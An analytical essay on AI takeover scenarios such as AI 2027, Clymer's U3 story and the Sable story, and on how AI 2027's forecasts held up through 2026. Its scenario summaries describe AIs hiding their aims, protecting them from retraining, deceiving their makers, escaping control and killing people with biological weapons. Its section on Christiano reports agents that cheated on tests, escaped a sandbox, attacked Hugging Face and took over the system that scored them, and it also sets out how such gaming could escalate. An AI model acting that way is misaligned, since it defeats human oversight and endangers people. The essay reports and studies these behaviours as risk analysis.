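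Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (February 2025) is also fiction, with a shorter timeline. A company called OpenEye trains a model, U3, that develops its own aims, hides them and spreads beyond the company's control. U3 eventually kills most people with a biological weapon and keeps a small number alive. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare and disturbingly plausible, but says that it is not a prediction and that he doesn't expect AI to progress so quickly or be so hard to control.

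### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) continues to the point that the 2021 story did not reach. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company invented to avoid singling out a real one. In mid-2025, OpenBrain's customers can ask an AI agent to order a burrito, but agents are unreliable and people share stories of their failures. Specialised coding agents are already changing programmers' work. By the end of the year, OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres and concentrating on AI that can speed up AI research, to stay ahead of its American rivals and China.

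Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this effect with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". If OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it, the multiplier is 1.5. The multiplier covers only improvements in algorithms, which they estimate to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, a multiplier of m speeds up progress as a whole by a factor of

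(1 + m) / 2.

A multiplier of 1.5 therefore makes overall progress 25 percent faster, and a multiplier of 3 doubles it.

A large multiplier also means that research reaches its limits sooner. If the cost of training a model with a given level of ability normally halves every year, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days. But if ordinary research would run out of improvements after five to ten years, the accelerated research would run out after 18 to 37 days.

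In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5. China's leader responds by nationalising the country's AI research and concentrating it at a nuclear power plant, while Chinese spies prepare to steal an American model. A cheaper version of Agent-1 appears in late 2026. AI takes some jobs and creates others, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

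In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to break into other computers, copy itself and avoid detection. The team doesn't know whether it would want to. OpenBrain keeps the model for internal use, but China steals it in February.

From March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which is better at programming than any human. By September it has Agent-4, which is also better at AI research and brings the multiplier to about 50. Training has given Agent-4 aims that OpenBrain never intended, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. Safety researchers find evidence of this, and in October a whistleblower leaks their concerns to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

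The story then splits. In the "race" ending, the committee fears losing to China and carries on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the government's trust and gains influence over nearly every important decision. American and Chinese AI systems arrange what looks like a peace agreement but serves their own interests. In 2030, once robots can run the economy without people, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. It then spreads into space.

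In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who establish that it has been lying. OpenBrain shuts it down, returns to an older type of system whose reasoning people can read, and builds safer successors from it. The United States still reaches superintelligence before China does, and the two countries make a deal. People become rich and no AI system takes control, but the few members of the committee hold extraordinary power.

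### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They discarded that draft and repeated the process. They say they were not aiming at any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

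The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems in a crisis. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Supplements give separate forecasts of computing power, when advanced AI will arrive, how fast progress will be after that, what goals AI systems might have, and security.

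These methods support different parts of the story. A tabletop exercise starts from a situation the organisers supply, so it can show how officials might react to a leaked memo, but not that a system like Agent-4 could exist by September 2027. Comments from 100 people can expose mistakes, but commenting does not imply agreement with the result. Readers have to rely on the team's extrapolations and judgement for the dates.

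The team admits that its extrapolations become much weaker after 2026. Until then, they mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the story, AI begins to accelerate its own development in 2027, and the team has to guess by how much. During that year, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The team calls this pace roughly its median guess but thinks it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so the same progress might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

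### Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, five months after AI 2027. Its story begins when a fictional company, Galvanic, gives a new model called Sable enormous computing power to work on famous unsolved math problems. Sable does much of its thinking in a form that people can't read. It works out that further training would change what it wants, and finds ways to protect its aims. Copies of Sable cooperate, escape the company's control, and acquire money and human helpers.

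Sable is not yet a superintelligence and still needs people to keep factories and power stations running. It releases an engineered disease that kills many people and leaves the rest dependent on AI for treatment and labour. When robots can replace the remaining workers, Sable makes itself far more intelligent and starts to use the Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes, which wipes out humanity as a side effect.

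Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they set the start of their story as close to the present as possible because a near future is easier to write. They are uncertain whether anything like it will happen soon. A later setting would have required inventing many more technologies, which would have distracted readers and made the story less plausible. They call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic" because it leaves out the strange accidents they expect of the real future. They think ten stories, or a hundred, would have been more convincing, but they had no time or space to write them.

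| Narrative | Dates | Actors | Main steps | Ending | Status its author gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, *What Failure Looks Like* | None | Society as a whole, many AI systems | People pursue what they can measure; influence-seeking systems spread | Gradual loss of control, or a sudden breakdown | A more realistic picture than the usual one |
| Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* | None | Competing companies | Companies automate and trade with one another | Humans lose what they need to survive | Examples of a general process |
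| Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like* | 2022–2026 | Real and unnamed companies, governments | Larger models, AI assistants, propaganda | Stops before AGI | The most realistic history he could write |
| Gwern, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* | "20XX" | One AI from a technology company | Escape, copying, rapid growth | Humanity destroyed | Fiction to help readers imagine a fast takeover |
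| Clymer, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | About two years from 2025 | OpenEye and U3 | Hidden aims, escape, biological attack | A few survivors under AI control | A plausible nightmare, not a prediction |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | Mid-2025 to about 2030 | OpenBrain, the US and Chinese governments | AI automates AI research; Agent-4 deceives its makers | Extinction, or a small committee in control | Best guess, and one of many possible futures |
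| Yudkowsky and Soares, the Sable story | The near future | Galvanic and Sable | Escape, human helpers, engineered disease, robots | Extinction | Illustration |

### Reasons for writing in detail

Kokotajlo and colleagues call predicting how superhuman AI would go in 2027 an impossible task. They compare it to predicting how a world war would go that year, but consider it harder because past wars offer more guidance. They think it is still worth trying, just as American officers rehearse a conflict over Taiwan. They give three reasons. First, claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. Second, writing out a full scenario makes the writers notice questions and connections they had overlooked, or revise how likely they think something is. Third, if they and their critics commit to concrete predictions, people can check years later who was right. They also planned to give thousands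 of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

The theft of Agent-2 is a good example of the second reason. A writer who has OpenBrain pulling ahead in January has to decide what China does in February, which can bring up theft, a possibility that someone asking only whether AI will take over might never consider. Once China has the model, OpenBrain can no longer slow down without risking its lead, so the theft affects the committee's choice in October. A list of separate risks could have included both theft and reckless haste without showing that theft makes the haste worse.

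Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, gave another reason in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a conversation with Patel. He argued that if an outcome is likely, it shouldn't be hard to give a few examples of how it might come about, though he accepted Yudkowsky's point that a superintelligence would find better plans than any human could describe. He compared this to the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer draws many random examples to see what a range of possibilities looks like. He then described several kinds of pathway, including cyberattacks on infrastructure, threats with biological weapons, and offers of technology to countries that cooperate.

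Failing Shulman's test would be stronger evidence than passing it. If people who considered takeover likely tried for years and could not describe a single workable example, that would be a reason to doubt them. But success would show little about how likely a takeover is, because writers describe the examples that come to mind, whereas a Monte Carlo simulation samples examples in proportion to their probability.

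Yudkowsky and Soares want their story to connect the abstract arguments in the first part of the book, and they note that a danger feels much more real to some people once they have vividly imagined it. They see every detail as another chance to be wrong, but accept that risk for the reader's sake. Kokotajlo and colleagues include details partly because details can be wrong, which lets other people check them.

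### What each label promises

The label an author gives a scenario determines which criticisms of it are fair. Clymer calls his story a nightmare, so to refute him a critic would have to show that it is too far-fetched to worry about, not just that it is unlikely.

Calling a scenario "one of many possible futures" is an even weaker claim, because the scenario only has to be possible. A critic can do little except find a contradiction in it or ask why the author chose it over the others.

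A story meant to illustrate an argument has to represent that argument. If the AI wins only because its makers forget to read the logs, the story shows the danger of careless employees, and the author still has to explain why careful ones would lose. It matters much less if the story's dates turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares make criticism of their dates harder to avoid, though, by choosing the earliest setting they could, since readers may well take that as a sign that they expect a takeover soon.

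"Best guess" is the strongest claim. It means that no other story with the same amount of detail is more probable, which is almost exactly the standard Kokotajlo set for himself in 2021. Every detailed story has a tiny chance of coming true, so to refute the claim, a critic has to offer an equally detailed story that is more likely.

Even a perfect best guess can be misleading, though. Take a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The best guess for each toss is heads, so someone who predicts ten tosses one at a time will write down ten heads. This is indeed the most probable exact sequence, with a chance of

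0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6 percent.

Any particular sequence of six heads and four tails is only about a fifth as likely as ten heads, but there are 210 such sequences, and together they have a 25 percent chance. A typical run therefore contains about four surprises, even though the most likely run has none. A team that writes a story period by period, choosing the most likely next event each time, will produce a future with fewer surprises than the real one. The tabletop exercises may have helped correct this, because players do things that the organisers don't expect.

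Kokotajlo and colleagues call AI 2027 both their best guess and one of many possible futures, and say their goal is predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo also hopes that the story "will rhyme with reality", which sounds like a lower standard. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median years were somewhat later. Yoshua Bengio's endorsement on the website recommends the scenario as a way to notice important questions and adds that nobody has a crystal ball.

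These descriptions are compatible, because the most likely of a million possible futures is still only one of them. But they let readers judge the scenario as a forecast when it gets something right and as a mere possibility when it gets something wrong. The two endings also cannot both be the best guess. The race ending is the better candidate, since the team wrote the slowdown ending specifically to be more hopeful.

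### How specific was Christiano in 2026?

Seven years after *What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano returned to the subject in the Hinton Lectures, three talks he gave in Toronto in November 2026. He now leads the Alignment Research Center and previously headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, but spoke only for himself. Wiblin (2026) published the lectures with an introduction in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

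Christiano opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions humans make today, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. But he would consider a takeover terrible even if everyone survived, because humans would no longer govern themselves.

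According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he described an AI system that first takes control of a company, then spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies, recruits human allies and keeps growing until it has displaced humanity. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) adds that he had in mind means such as cyberattacks, manipulation, new weapons, and control of robots and infrastructure. This outline gives an order of events and a rough deadline, but it would fit any leading AI company equally well.

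Christiano based the outline on a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. In Christiano's account, the agents found that cheating was the quickest way to complete their tasks, then realised they would lose points if the evaluators noticed. They escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and code, to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. Within a week they controlled part of OpenAI's own systems and were giving themselves high scores. Christiano asked what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 failed in the same way.

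The incident lets him be more concrete than he could before. In a February 2023 talk to other researchers on the same subject, recorded as *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), he warned that it would be "a little bit on the crazier end". In Toronto he granted that the July events would have sounded like wild science fiction a year earlier. He also found it peculiar that people could end up in a conflict with programs they had written, and he spent the whole first lecture on why that might happen before turning to how the programs could win.

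He was much less willing to be exact about probabilities. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, he saw no sound basis for calculating them, and he called any number a subjective opinion. His own was that a takeover would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he expected companies to move more slowly than that. El Diario de Sonora reported the coin flip as the chance of a takeover in the next few years and left out the condition.

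Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. By November he was more worried. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year was more like 10 percent than 1 percent. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. He had changed his mind because of how well AI systems were doing research in mathematics and computer science, and because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. He told his Toronto audience that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than the previous decade had.

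In the interview, Christiano said it was urgent to find out whether AI capable of overthrowing the government was three, six or twelve months away. He wanted companies to slow down, but feared that somebody would steal a powerful model while its developer held it back for safety. In AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2 creates almost the same problem.

The July incident is good evidence for the early part of his pathway. Agents cheated, tried to hide it, broke into another organisation and took over the system that scored them. But according to Wiblin's summary of the lectures, the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Sceptics doubt exactly those steps, so the incident cannot settle the disagreement.

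Zvi explains how the missing steps might follow. An AI system that faces a hard enough task may do best by seizing control of the grading. It then needs to keep its makers from undoing this, so it may secretly compromise the whole company, and then need still more power to keep the company safe from outsiders. He suspects that many people don't believe an incident could escalate like this, and he lists several ways it might stop: the system might be satisfied once it had its high score, it might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice what had happened while reversing it was still practical.

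## How was AI 2027 received, and how has it held up?

AI 2027 reached far beyond the people who usually read about AI safety. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, reported that within a few weeks of its publication in April 2025, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched Patel interview Kokotajlo and Alexander. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI and appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and the commentator Glenn Beck's show. Marcus noted that Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read it. Bengio endorsed it on the website.

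Some critics of AI 2027 disliked its mixture of story and forecast, some feared its influence, and others examined the calculations behind its dates. Many also took the year in the title for a prediction.

### A thriller with citations

Marcus, who also multiplied the probabilities of the story's steps and got a result near zero, calls AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He thinks its interactive charts and citations make it look like science, but that it persuades through narrative techniques, which the novelist Ewan Morrison helped him spot. Each new agent is far better than the last, but there is little in the text about how anyone would build it. When the technical story gets thin, the scene moves to Washington, and readers learn about Agent-3 through a briefing to the president. The language is fairly neutral at first and becomes more emotional as the AI systems turn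 into characters.

The missing mechanisms would be hard for any forecaster to supply, since anyone who could explain exactly how to build Agent-3 could start building it. Forecasters have to extrapolate from trends instead. Marcus's better point is that the trends may not extend to everything. In the story, Agent-2 learns largely from synthetic data, which is training examples that AI systems produce. Marcus accepts that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody can check a synthetic answer about how a drone war between India and Pakistan would go, so he expects much less progress on questions of that kind.

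He is also right that readers of the main text alone won't see the team's doubts. An appendix, which he calls thoughtful, gives three forecasts of when AI will surpass human programmers. Only one puts the chance by 2027 as high as 50 percent, and all three allow for a much later date.

Marcus's own predictions have a mixed record. He doubted that AI agents would be great at AI research by the end of 2025, and the team later conceded that AI had sped up research less than they had predicted in the story. But he also thought such agents would probably remain buggy demonstrations "for years". By November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), many OpenAI employees were each using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI resources a day, which suggests that the agents were more than demonstrations.

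### Does it feed the race?

Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to slow the race to build superintelligence. Marcus shares that aim but thinks the scenario speeds it up. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money by persuading investors that AGI is imminent, so outsiders who write gripping stories about its arrival are doing the companies' marketing for them. He also thinks that a plot in which the United States and China race for superintelligence will encourage hawks in both countries to spend more on winning. He would prefer an international research effort on AI safety, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, and complains that the scenario leaves out the possibility of working with China.

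That last complaint applies only to the race ending, the one Marcus reviewed. The slowdown ending includes a deal with China, but the United States reaches superintelligence first, so the country that wins the race benefits even in the hopeful ending.

Marcus doesn't name an investor or official who acted differently because of AI 2027, and its influence would be hard to separate from that of the companies' own announcements. But the mechanism is believable, because a reader can accept the date and ignore the warning. Someone who finishes the story convinced that superintelligence is two years away may conclude that everyone should stop or, like the committee in the race ending, that their own side should hurry.

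### The model behind the dates

The most technical criticism concerned a supplement that forecast when AI would surpass the best human programmers. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The time horizon had been doubling at regular intervals, but the forecast gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the one before, a trend the team called superexponential.

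A small calculation shows why this assumption matters so much. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. Then n doublings take

60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

Ten doublings take 39 months and twenty take 53. However many doublings there are, the total never reaches 60 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite within five years. The starting point hardly matters, because an AI system that begins with a time horizon a thousand times shorter needs about ten extra doublings, which add only 14 months. If every doubling took 6 months, those ten would add five years.

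Peter Johnson, a commenter on Reddit and LessWrong, joked that under this model even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to AGI within a few years. The blogger titotal, who had tested the chess analogy against Stockfish, made a similar objection in a long critique in June 2025. Titotal also pointed out that a graph the team had widely shared did not show what the model predicted.

The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built the superexponential trend in a "quick-and-dirty way" that does not work for arbitrary starting points. It still considered such a trend a real possibility for present AI systems, because they might learn general skills that carry over from shorter tasks to longer ones. It also said that its views were influenced more by its second method, which starts from test scores and estimates how long the remaining gaps would take to close. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge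 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the graph contained an error.

The team has since moved closer to its critics. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how superexponential the trend is, which leads to vastly different dates. The team now prefers to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. It estimates how quickly uplift minus one doubles, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5.

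Steve Newman criticised AI 2027's forecast of what happens after AI surpasses human programmers. AI 2027 estimated that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years without help from AI, but expected AI to compress this into roughly a year. Newman calculated that research would have to go about 250 times faster. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that a job can't go more than 1/f times faster if a share f of it still runs at the old speed. A 250-fold speed-up is therefore impossible if more than 0.4 percent of the work stays at human speed, and Newman expected at least one such bottleneck.

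The team endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI systems are better than the best human researchers at everything, no task has to wait for a human. He accepted that the objection has some force before that point. He also thought a shortage of computing power for experiments could be a serious bottleneck, but he suggested that the typical researcher at an AI company may be ten times worse than the best at using that power, so AI systems far better than any human might get a hundred times more from the same computers. That estimate extends a trend among humans well beyond the human range, where nobody has been able to check it.

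Other objections concerned particular events. The writer Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could make an advanced data centre 15 to 17 percent more expensive. The team replied that the computing power used for the largest AI systems grows about fourfold each year, so a 17 percent rise in cost would mean a delay of only about six weeks.

### A year in the title

None of AI 2027's authors thought events would probably move as fast as the story says. When Lunt published rival predictions with longer timelines, one AI 2027 author commented that "we actually all agree on that". The team chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, which doesn't mean he thought it more likely than not.

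Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 17 percent in 2028, 13 percent in 2029, 10 percent in 2030, and 40 percent later or never. Her modal, or most likely, year is 2027. Her median year is 2029, because the chance that the milestone arrives by the end of that year is 20 + 17 + 13 = 50 percent. She can call 2027 the most likely year and still expect the milestone not to arrive that year, since she gives that an 80 percent chance.

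If 2027 passes without the event, she removes that year and divides the other probabilities by 0.8. Her modal year becomes 2028, with 21 percent, and her median year becomes 2030. A newspaper could report that she had postponed her forecast, although she had made no mistake and had learned only that the event didn't happen in 2027.

But a forecaster can't use this defence forever. An onlooker might begin with equal trust in her and in a sceptic who gives each year a 2 percent chance. A quiet 2027 should lower the onlooker's trust in the forecaster only slightly, from 50 to 45 percent. If 2028 and 2029 are quiet too, it should fall to about 35 percent.

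Alexander gave the team's actual forecasts at publication in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was 2027 when the project began in the summer of 2024, but had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. Alexander and other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would move more slowly in about four out of five futures.

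One of the team's bets, with the researcher Jan Kulveit, shows how modest its expectations were. Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*. The team wins $800 if, as of April 2028, the new scenario has been at least as accurate, and loses $100 otherwise. It would break even on average with only a one-in-nine chance of winning, but the blog post announcing the bet still joked that the team was "basically giving money away to Jan".

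In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published soon after the scenario, researcher Max Harms explained why the median was later than the mode. *AI 2027* was written by repeatedly asking what the most plausible next step would be, and Harms points out that people who plan construction or software projects this way usually finish late. A war, a terrorist attack or a severe law could delay AI much more than any lucky breakthrough could speed it up. The AI Futures Project made the same point with numbers in response to a slower scenario by a reader called Yitzi, which included a stock-market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests. If each has a 30 percent chance and they are independent, none of them belongs in the most likely story, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent.

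Harms therefore predicted that something unlikely would happen that the scenario had left out, so people would look back and call the scenario too fast. He saw no way to prevent this, but he wished the authors had forecast the backlash somewhere more visible than a footnote.

### Postponed

The backlash came more than a year before 2027 began, after Kokotajlo said publicly in November 2025 that he expected AGI later than the scenario had it. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. Marcus added that it would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and that American policy and much of the economy rested on a fantasy.

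Krishnan's reaction suggests that at least one influential reader took the year as a promise, as Harms had feared. But the difference between the mode and the median explains only part of the episode, because the team's estimates had also changed. In December it released a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of programming about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. According to the post describing the new model, much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate programming. In January 2026 the team clarified how its forecasts had changed since AI 2027.

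### Grading the first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They gave each quantitative prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means reality kept up with the story and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. They grouped the predictions by category and combined the results in several ways, which gave overall paces between 58 and 66 percent, and they summarized these as roughly 65 percent. The unweighted average was 75 percent, but they considered that a worse measure.

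| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming | Rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Time horizon at 80% success, against the corrected curve | Pace of 1 | Pace of 1.04 |
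| Time horizon at 80% success, against the faulty graph | Pace of 1 | Pace of 0.66 |

The last two rows compare the same AI systems with different curves. Progress was on schedule by the curve the team had meant to publish, but a third slower than the graph it did publish. A reader who relied on the published graph is justified in using the lower figure.

In the story, the takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence fills 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow down. In July they added a note that newer data suggested a pace of about 75 percent. Dividing by 0.75 instead gives a takeoff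 from August 2027 to the end of 2028, before any adjustment for slower growth.

The 65 percent average came mostly from measures such as test scores and data centre construction. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, uplift (how much AI speeds up AI research) had reached only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted. That was much more damaging to the forecast than a low score on valuation, because almost everything after 2026 in AI 2027 depends on this speedup. One of the scenario's authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which suggested that customers were finding real uses for AI. But AI can be useful to customers without doing much to speed up AI research.

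By spring the team was predicting earlier dates again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In August the team shortened its timelines slightly more.

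### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, four METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed roughly 15 employees and examined test scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

They concluded that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain.

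*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR would not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Marcus had expected AI to advance quickly on those tasks, so the finding does not refute his doubts about other tasks.

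Employees gave far higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered casually and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company as much.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its work, but it needs their permission to see internal information. Mother Jones reports that one co-author declined a job Anthropic offered during the project.

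The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. This can be true even if METR is right about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

### 2027 after all

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now focus on the arrival of the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. All six authors think this will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

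| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median: 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median: 2028; his mode: 2027 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of programming | Kokotajlo's median: 2029; Lifland's: early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
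| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All six authors: probably in 2027 |

The table shows that in November 2026 the team expected faster AI progress than it had when it published AI 2027. Because the milestones differ, the table doesn't show a single forecast moving back and forth.

Lifland and colleagues started from the part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. If research goes a times as fast as before, and AI accounts for a share s of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is

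1 + s × (a − 1).

With a at 1.9 and s at 0.8, this is about 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's record of how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their productivity gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from running their existing model many times and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

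That last method is risky when the measurement is so uncertain. If the model assigned only a 4 percent chance to a rough estimate, the true speed-up is probably somewhat smaller than the estimate. Keeping only the histories that match the estimate then tends to make predicted progress too fast. The straight-line method does not have this flaw, but it uses the same test scores.

Lifland and colleagues also say that the speed-up puts Anthropic five months ahead of AI 2027. This comparison is uncertain too. By the scenario's formula, (1 + m)/2, a speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to an R&D progress multiplier m of 2.4, which lies between Agent-1's 1.5 in early 2026 and Agent-2's 3 in January 2027, so real progress is about on schedule. At the low end of METR's range, a total acceleration of 1.3, the speed-up due to AI is only 1.24, which the scenario reaches in early 2026, and real progress would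 be most of a year behind. METR's evidence is much more favorable to the scenario than the grading of 2025 was, but it doesn't show exactly where we are on the scenario's timeline.

Zvi was more cautious. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the default. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration of AI R&D for months, and that anyone who changed their mind a lot because of METR should have done so earlier. But the companies benefit when people believe them, so it was reasonable to wait for an outside check, even a heavily redacted one.

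Marcus and the team now disagree about predictions that can be checked by January 2029. If AI able to do nearly all the work of human experts exists before then, Marcus's prediction about Trump's second term will look badly wrong. If the superhuman researcher doesn't arrive in 2027 and nobody has slowed AI down, the six authors will have missed a date they called likely, and this time the difference between a mode and a median won't excuse the miss.

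### Nine minutes of real work

In November, OpenAI published its own research on acceleration. Using a measure similar to METR's, it found that its models' rate of improvement had increased only slightly, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI also released more detailed data than Anthropic had allowed METR to publish.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses company data to argue that AI 2027 and similar forecasts are badly misleading. METR measures its time horizon on tidy tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. Claude Mythos Preview could complete four-hour tasks of this kind with 80 percent success in early 2026. But OpenAI and Google have also reported their AI systems' success rates on tasks from the companies' own work. From these figures, Naam finds that the systems reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.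 The OpenAI figure has already been adjusted upward to account for failures caused by vague instructions, unsolvable tasks or faulty tools.

Estimates based on tests are therefore 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 forecast overestimated the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold. He acknowledges that AI 2027 had warned that tests might exaggerate what AI can do in real work, but people expected the gap to be tenfold at most.

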